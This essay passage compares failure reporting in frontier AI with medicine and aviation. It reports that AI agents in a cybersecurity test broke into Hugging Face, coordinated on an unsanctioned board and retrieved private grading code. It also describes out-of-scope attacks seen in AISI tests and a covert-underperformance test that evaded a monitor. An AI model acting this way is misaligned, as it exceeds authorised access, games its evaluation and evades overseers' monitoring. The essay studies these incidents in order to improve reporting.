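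OpenAI confirmed the failure, but the public learned mostly from the press what kind of failure it was. The company doesn't appear to have published the test results in nearly as much detail as a system card would give. Its decision to change a release plan because of a bad result is still good evidence of a learning culture, but other developers can't check their own models for the same fault without knowing more about it.

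Developers sometimes publish a model card only after releasing the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, despite promising governments that it would publish models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. Google said on 2 April 2025 that the documents were "forthcoming", but it had still not published a card a week later. By July, Google had published enough for the Future of Life Institute to rate its reporting on the model's biological and chemical tests as moderately detailed. Late reporting is better than none, but people had already been using the model without this information.

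Companies also run experiments unrelated to a release. Google DeepMind researchers published a clear failure in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). A sparse autoencoder is a tool meant to split a network's internal activity into parts that people can understand. The team tested whether it could help detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on the network's activity, did better, especially on kinds of data not seen in training. The team then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

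This negative result is unusually useful because many laboratories had invested in sparse autoencoders and the researchers compared them with a strong baseline. They published it as a blog post, so they didn't have to persuade conference reviewers that a failure was significant. But the failure concerned a research tool, so admitting it didn't put a product at risk.

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's reviews

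Developers track the risk that AI will speed up AI research, leaving less time to notice and fix problems. In its September card, Anthropic described its models' effect on the pace of its research as "in line with current trends". It added that testing by METR, an independent evaluator, was consistent with its own assessment that the risk was low.

Two months later, METR (2026) estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

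METR's finding doesn't show that Anthropic misled anyone on purpose. The pace may have changed between August and October, and a company can underestimate a trend while it is happening. METR also had access to internal data for the November assessment, so its view may have changed because it had more information. If so, an outside test that agrees with the developer is less reassuring when the tester has less access.

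Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, since publishing ways to speed up research could increase the risk that the report is about. The reason is also convenient for Anthropic, because the evidence may be commercially valuable. Readers can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves, but they know that it exists and that METR found it important.

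Anthropic deserves some credit for letting an outsider examine internal data and publish a critical conclusion. Five days after the assessment, the company said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026), published in August, found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

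OpenAI also published a technical report. The Astra card describes what OpenAI changed after the break-in but not who first noticed the break-in. If OpenAI's own monitoring detected it, the safeguards partly worked, but if the victim had to report it, they seem to have failed.

The break-in had a victim outside the company, so OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret. A related event is a better test of the company's openness, because outsiders would probably never have learned of it if OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed the test's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). However, OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the break-in when it disclosed this.

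OpenAI responded with several steps that safety researchers look for. It tightened controls on training and testing, and later required monitoring that can alert a person to stop the work for all internal uses of Astra with tools. It paused workloads that didn't comply. It also created a test based on the incident, in which a model is given a very hard hacking task, with the answer also stored on an easier target that it is forbidden to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra did so in none.

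OpenAI cautions that a score of zero in one artificial setting doesn't show that Astra will respect every boundary, and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute supports this. The institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra carried out attacks outside the task in 60 of 499 attempts (12%). When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often identified the setting as possibly simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one.

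The institute based this test on real cases in which models had attacked public software projects. Anthropic said that recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests had led it to raise its estimate of alignment risk. Both organisations could learn from these incidents because someone had made them public.

Disclosure can also create legal risk. California claimed in November that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If courts use companies' own reports against them, companies will have a reason to report less. But promising never to sue a company that reports would be the kind of blanket amnesty that Reason rejects.

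### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026).

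Both deadlines are short, but they apply only to events that meet the definition. SB 53 covers four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

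Three of the four items require harm, so the law mostly leaves out near misses, though the item on deception is an important exception. New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's, and its definition appears to be similar.

The Hugging Face break-in may not meet the definition. Nobody was injured, and the agents were taking a test, though not one designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's duty to report it could depend on whether the agents deceived the company and how much the event raised the risk of catastrophe. Nora's near miss with the faulty script would not meet the definition.

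If companies had to report every near miss within 72 hours, they might overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, or define "near miss" so narrowly that few events counted. A confidential scheme with a simple form might collect more useful information, but neither law creates one for ordinary near misses.

SB 53 also lets the state fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The fine gives developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague, because a promise to pause development at a precise danger level is much easier to break than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing. The same assessment found that most of the 12 frameworks it examined used such vague language for important decisions.

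### Speak-up policies and safety indices

The law does more for people who report problems. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. The updates closely match Reason's advice that people who report should hear back.

Outsiders often use safety indices to find out whether companies support people who speak up. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asked seven reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

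The grades rely largely on public documents, supplemented by a survey that only five companies completed. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, and all three were among the four companies that didn't respond. They may have weaker safety practices or may just disclose less. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safeguards. Several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, which may make them stricter.

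*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is narrower and more transparent about its scoring. It applies 65 criteria and gives a quotation and a reason for each score. The median company scored 18%, and seven of the 12 got zero for internal audit. A company that combined the best practice from every rival would score 54%, so companies could score much higher by adopting practices already in use.

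But these scores measure written commitments, so a company whose managers welcome bad news could score zero if it hasn't written the practice down. A single company-wide grade would also hide differences between teams, like those Edmondson found between hospital units. An anonymous staff survey, broken down by team, would be more informative.

### Why outsiders can't count unreported failures

Policymakers have to act on what companies and researchers choose to publish. *Reproducibility* argues that when negative results stay private, officials get a limited view of AI's weaknesses, and companies that know more can use that knowledge to shape regulation in their favour.

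Someone inside a company could estimate how many failures go unreported by comparing two independent records, much as biologists estimate the size of fish populations. Suppose staff report 30 failures in a year, automatic logs record 40, and 12 appear in both. Staff reported 12 of the 40 logged failures, or 30%. If they reported the same share of all failures, the total is about 30 / 0.3 = 100. The two records contain 58 different failures, so about 42 would be missing from both.

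The method works only if the two records are independent. If both tend to include the obvious failures, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Outsiders can't do the calculation because they don't have either record. They see only the failures that a company discloses, a journalist uncovers or a victim notices.

Some failures of AI agents may also be missing from the company's own records. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on programming tasks and avoid detection, then ran the first layer of its real monitoring system on the results. The monitor caught 2.1% of the cases. If monitors caught the same share of real cases, there would be nearly 50 for each one they found. Astra did this only because researchers told it to, so the test measures only its ability to hide poor performance. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform covertly.

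## Medicine and aviation: how reporting improved in other fields

Medicine is a useful test of whether a field that hides failed studies can learn to report failures honestly. Medical researchers published selectively for decades, and an unreported mistake in a hospital can kill. Aviation is a less direct test, because pilots don't build careers on papers, but it has one of the best-known systems for reporting near misses.

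### What drug trials left out

Companies that want to sell a drug in the United States must send their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so researchers can compare what the regulator saw with what doctors could read. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) did this for 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published (publication bias), 11 were published in a form that made them look positive (outcome reporting bias), and 3 were published as failures. Someone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

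The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, published *Clinical Trial Registration* in 2004. The editors said they would consider a trial that began enrolling after 1 July 2005 only if researchers had entered it in a free public registry before the first patient joined. The entry had to give the hypothesis, the planned number of patients and the primary outcome, which is the main measure of whether the treatment works. There would then be a public record of the trial even if its results were never published, and readers could check whether researchers had replaced the primary outcome with one that made the treatment look better.

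Drug companies objected that registration would cause delays and reveal their plans to competitors. The editors replied that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks. They later reported in *Update on Trials Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) that the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, had grown from 13,153 trials before the rule to 22,714 one month after it took effect, and to more than 40,000 by April 2007. Some of the early increase came from trials already under way, which had until September 2005 to register.

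Registering a trial doesn't ensure that its results are published. The US Congress addressed this in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, which required registration of most later-stage trials of drugs and devices. It also required sponsors to post summary results, normally within a year of finishing the main measurements, and allowed fines for those who didn't.

Many sponsors still missed the legal deadline for reporting trial results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials that were due to report. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% and eventually for 64%. The researchers blamed weak enforcement. Those figures are several years old, and some of the results missing from the registry may have appeared in journals. But anyone can look up which trials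 are overdue, which isn't possible for machine learning experiments.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

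The later trials also suggest how registration could have lowered the success rate. In 12 of the 25, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. If they hadn't named a primary outcome in advance, they could have presented that benefit as the main finding, and the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one.

Registration may not be the only cause. Because all the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, the effect of registration can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which left less for a new treatment to add. The NHLBI also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a move to tougher comparisons, since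 about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods.

They list each trial's primary outcome. Among trials that measured deaths, heart attacks or similar events, about 7 of 13 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards, so a change in what trials measured does not fully explain the gap. About half of the earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, measured intermediate signs such as blood pressure or narrowed arteries, which are often easier to improve than survival.

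The study provides little evidence about the effects of the 2005 rule or the 2007 law, because 13 of the 25 later trials were already in print by the end of 2004. The NHLBI had adopted registration early. Since 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, many researchers probably registered when their trials were already under way. Kaplan and Irvin say their design can't establish a cause. Given the 12 trials with a benefit on another measure, registration probably explains part of the fall, but nobody can say how much.

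### What hospitals miss

Study registration does not cover errors in patient care, such as a nurse giving the wrong dose. Hospitals rely on staff to report these incidents, and the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice checked how well this works. Its inspectors identified cases of harm among patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded them.

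HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff had reported only 14% of patient harm events to these systems. In 61% of cases, staff hadn't thought the event was reportable. In the other 25%, they usually reported that kind of event but hadn't done so this time.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events and recorded 94 (35%), and it was unclear whether they had recorded the rest. Hospitals were no better at recording severe harm than temporary harm.

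The first study counted only incident reports, while the second also counted events found through other kinds of surveillance, so the rise from 14% to 35% doesn't show that staff became more willing to report. Hospitals found most of the 94 events by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time.

Hospitals often recorded an event without investigating it or changing anything. The inspectors had enough information on 48 of the recorded events, and hospitals had investigated 17 of those and made changes after 11. If the 48 are typical, only about 8% of all the harm events led to a change. Hospitals were legally required to report 15 of the 94 events to federal or state authorities, but they reported only 5.

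Some of this harm was an unavoidable complication of treatment, so a missing report doesn't always mean a hidden mistake. Even so, much of the harm on hospital wards still goes unreported, although medicine now has a public register of its experiments. Better rules for publishing research didn't fix incident reporting, and there was no obvious reason to expect that they would. Edmondson's hospital study supports this, since willingness to report differed between units of the same profession.

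### How a pilot's report travels

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021). The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to pass the details to pilots at other airlines.

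The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who filed them. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, many in aviation still had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how it works:

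1. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers or anyone else can describe an unsafe event or situation on a short form.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days. They send reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.
3. If the hazard needs attention, NASA removes identifying details and alerts an organisation that can deal with it.
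4. An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up what happened.
5. NASA cuts off the strip with the reporter's name, stamps it with the time and returns it as a receipt. It keeps no copy of the strip and later destroys the original report.
6. NASA puts selected reports, without names, in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The receipt matters if the pilot broke a rule. The FAA can't use the report itself, but it may learn of the violation another way, such as from a controller. It can then record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot mailed or delivered a report to NASA within 10 days. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and if the FAA hadn't found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The scheme is close to Reason's just culture,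 but this doesn't independently confirm his theory, because he took some of his conditions for good reporting from the scheme.

People who file reports can see results. After one report about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would repaint and enlarge them. Reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, according to an anniversary issue of NASA's newsletter *CALLBACK* (2026). NASA has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It has no authority to correct hazards, so it depends on others to act.

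None of this measures how many lives the system has saved. NASA concedes that nobody can know which accidents the system prevented, and flying became safer for many other reasons over the same 50 years.

### Why the reports can't be counted as accidents

Filing a report is voluntary, and some people don't know about the system. Several people may report the same event, and NASA doesn't verify what they write. Pilots who have broken a rule also have an extra reason to file. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to estimate trends or how common a problem is, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

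NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%. Far fewer aircraft were flying during the pandemic, so the drop isn't evidence that individual flights became safer.

A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'* reports that NASA called the 2023 surge a good sign. Perhaps it was, but the 2023 total of 106,087 was slightly below the 2019 total, so much of the surge may reflect the return of normal air traffic.

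### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation had run this system for more than 40 years when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading.

Kroll and colleagues say business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around the new software. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had worked well in a military tanker. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and the company didn't tell pilots about the differences. Regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year.

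After the second crash, The Dallas Morning News found at least five complaints from pilots about the MAX in NASA's database. In one, from November 2018, four months before that crash, a captain called the flight manual inadequate. But NASA couldn't order Boeing to change the aircraft, and pilots can't report a design decision that nobody has told them about. The people who knew most about the software worked for Boeing. Anyone may file a report, but NASA's monthly count has no separate category for design engineers.

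One company's failure shows that a strong reporting system for an industry can't guarantee good decisions inside a firm, though it doesn't show that the system is useless. Kroll and colleagues argue that critics need information, independence and protection from retaliation as well as permission to object, and that the organisation must agree in advance that some objections will stop the work.

### Which conditions exist for AI

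Four conditions seem to have mattered in medicine and aviation, though neither field met all of them everywhere:

| Condition | Medicine | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A duty to register or report | Strong for starting a trial, weaker in practice for results and hospital harm | Compulsory for accidents, voluntary for near misses | Compulsory for some serious incidents, but no general duty to register safety tests |
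| An independent recipient | Public trial registries outside the companies' control | NASA | No equivalent of NASA appears to exist |
| Protection for reporters | Less important for trials, since registering one admits no fault | NASA deletes names, and the FAA waives penalties for honest mistakes | Some laws protect staff from their employer, but not from penalties for honest mistakes |
| Visible use of reports | Anyone can search the trial registries, but few hospital reports lead to changes | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Scattered disclosures by developers and outside evaluators |

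The last two conditions would be fairly easy to copy. NASA already runs a similar scheme for railways, and people in healthcare, firefighting and cybersecurity have built their own. An independent body could run one for AI developers' staff. Nora could then report her faulty test script without the report going to her manager or to an official who might fine the company.

Removing names from reports would protect a researcher at a frontier AI company less than it protects a pilot. NASA receives thousands of reports a month from people at many airlines and airports, so a report of a missed altitude is hard to trace to one person. Only a few companies train frontier models, and a description of an unusual failure might identify the company, and perhaps the team, to others in the field. To prevent this, the organization that receives the reports might have to combine several incidents or wait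 months before publishing.

Competition is also a bigger obstacle in AI. A pilot's report seldom contains a trade secret, but an account of how a model went wrong in training may reveal how the company trains its models. Drug companies raised a similar objection but registered their trials anyway because they wanted to publish in the journals that doctors read. AI developers can sell a model without publishing a paper, so a conference that required registration would have much less influence over them, though a regulator or a large customer would have more.

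Registration also suits some AI experiments better than others. A drug trial takes years and clearly starts when the first patient enrols, but a researcher may start dozens of training runs in a day. Registering every run would produce a huge list that few people would read. Developers could more usefully register the main safety tests for a release, stating in advance the questions, the number of attempts and the score that would stop the launch. Like a registered report, this would fix the main choices before anyone saw the results. Outsiders would still need a way to check that no one had run the test before registering it.

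A duty to report depends on an agreed definition of failure. Aviation has many clearly defined failures, such as an aircraft leaving its assigned altitude. Dobbe wrote in 2022 that the criteria for identifying AI safety risks in complex social settings were still unclear and contested. Hospitals have tracked harm for much longer and still disagree about what counts. In the later federal study, 46% of the events hospitals missed were ones that staff hadn't considered to be harm. The inspectors' recommendation for a common set of definitions remains open. NASA avoids much of this problem by accepting reports of anything the reporter considers unsafe and letting analysts sort them afterwards. AI developers could start a voluntary scheme on the same basis now, while lawmakers work out which failures companies must report.
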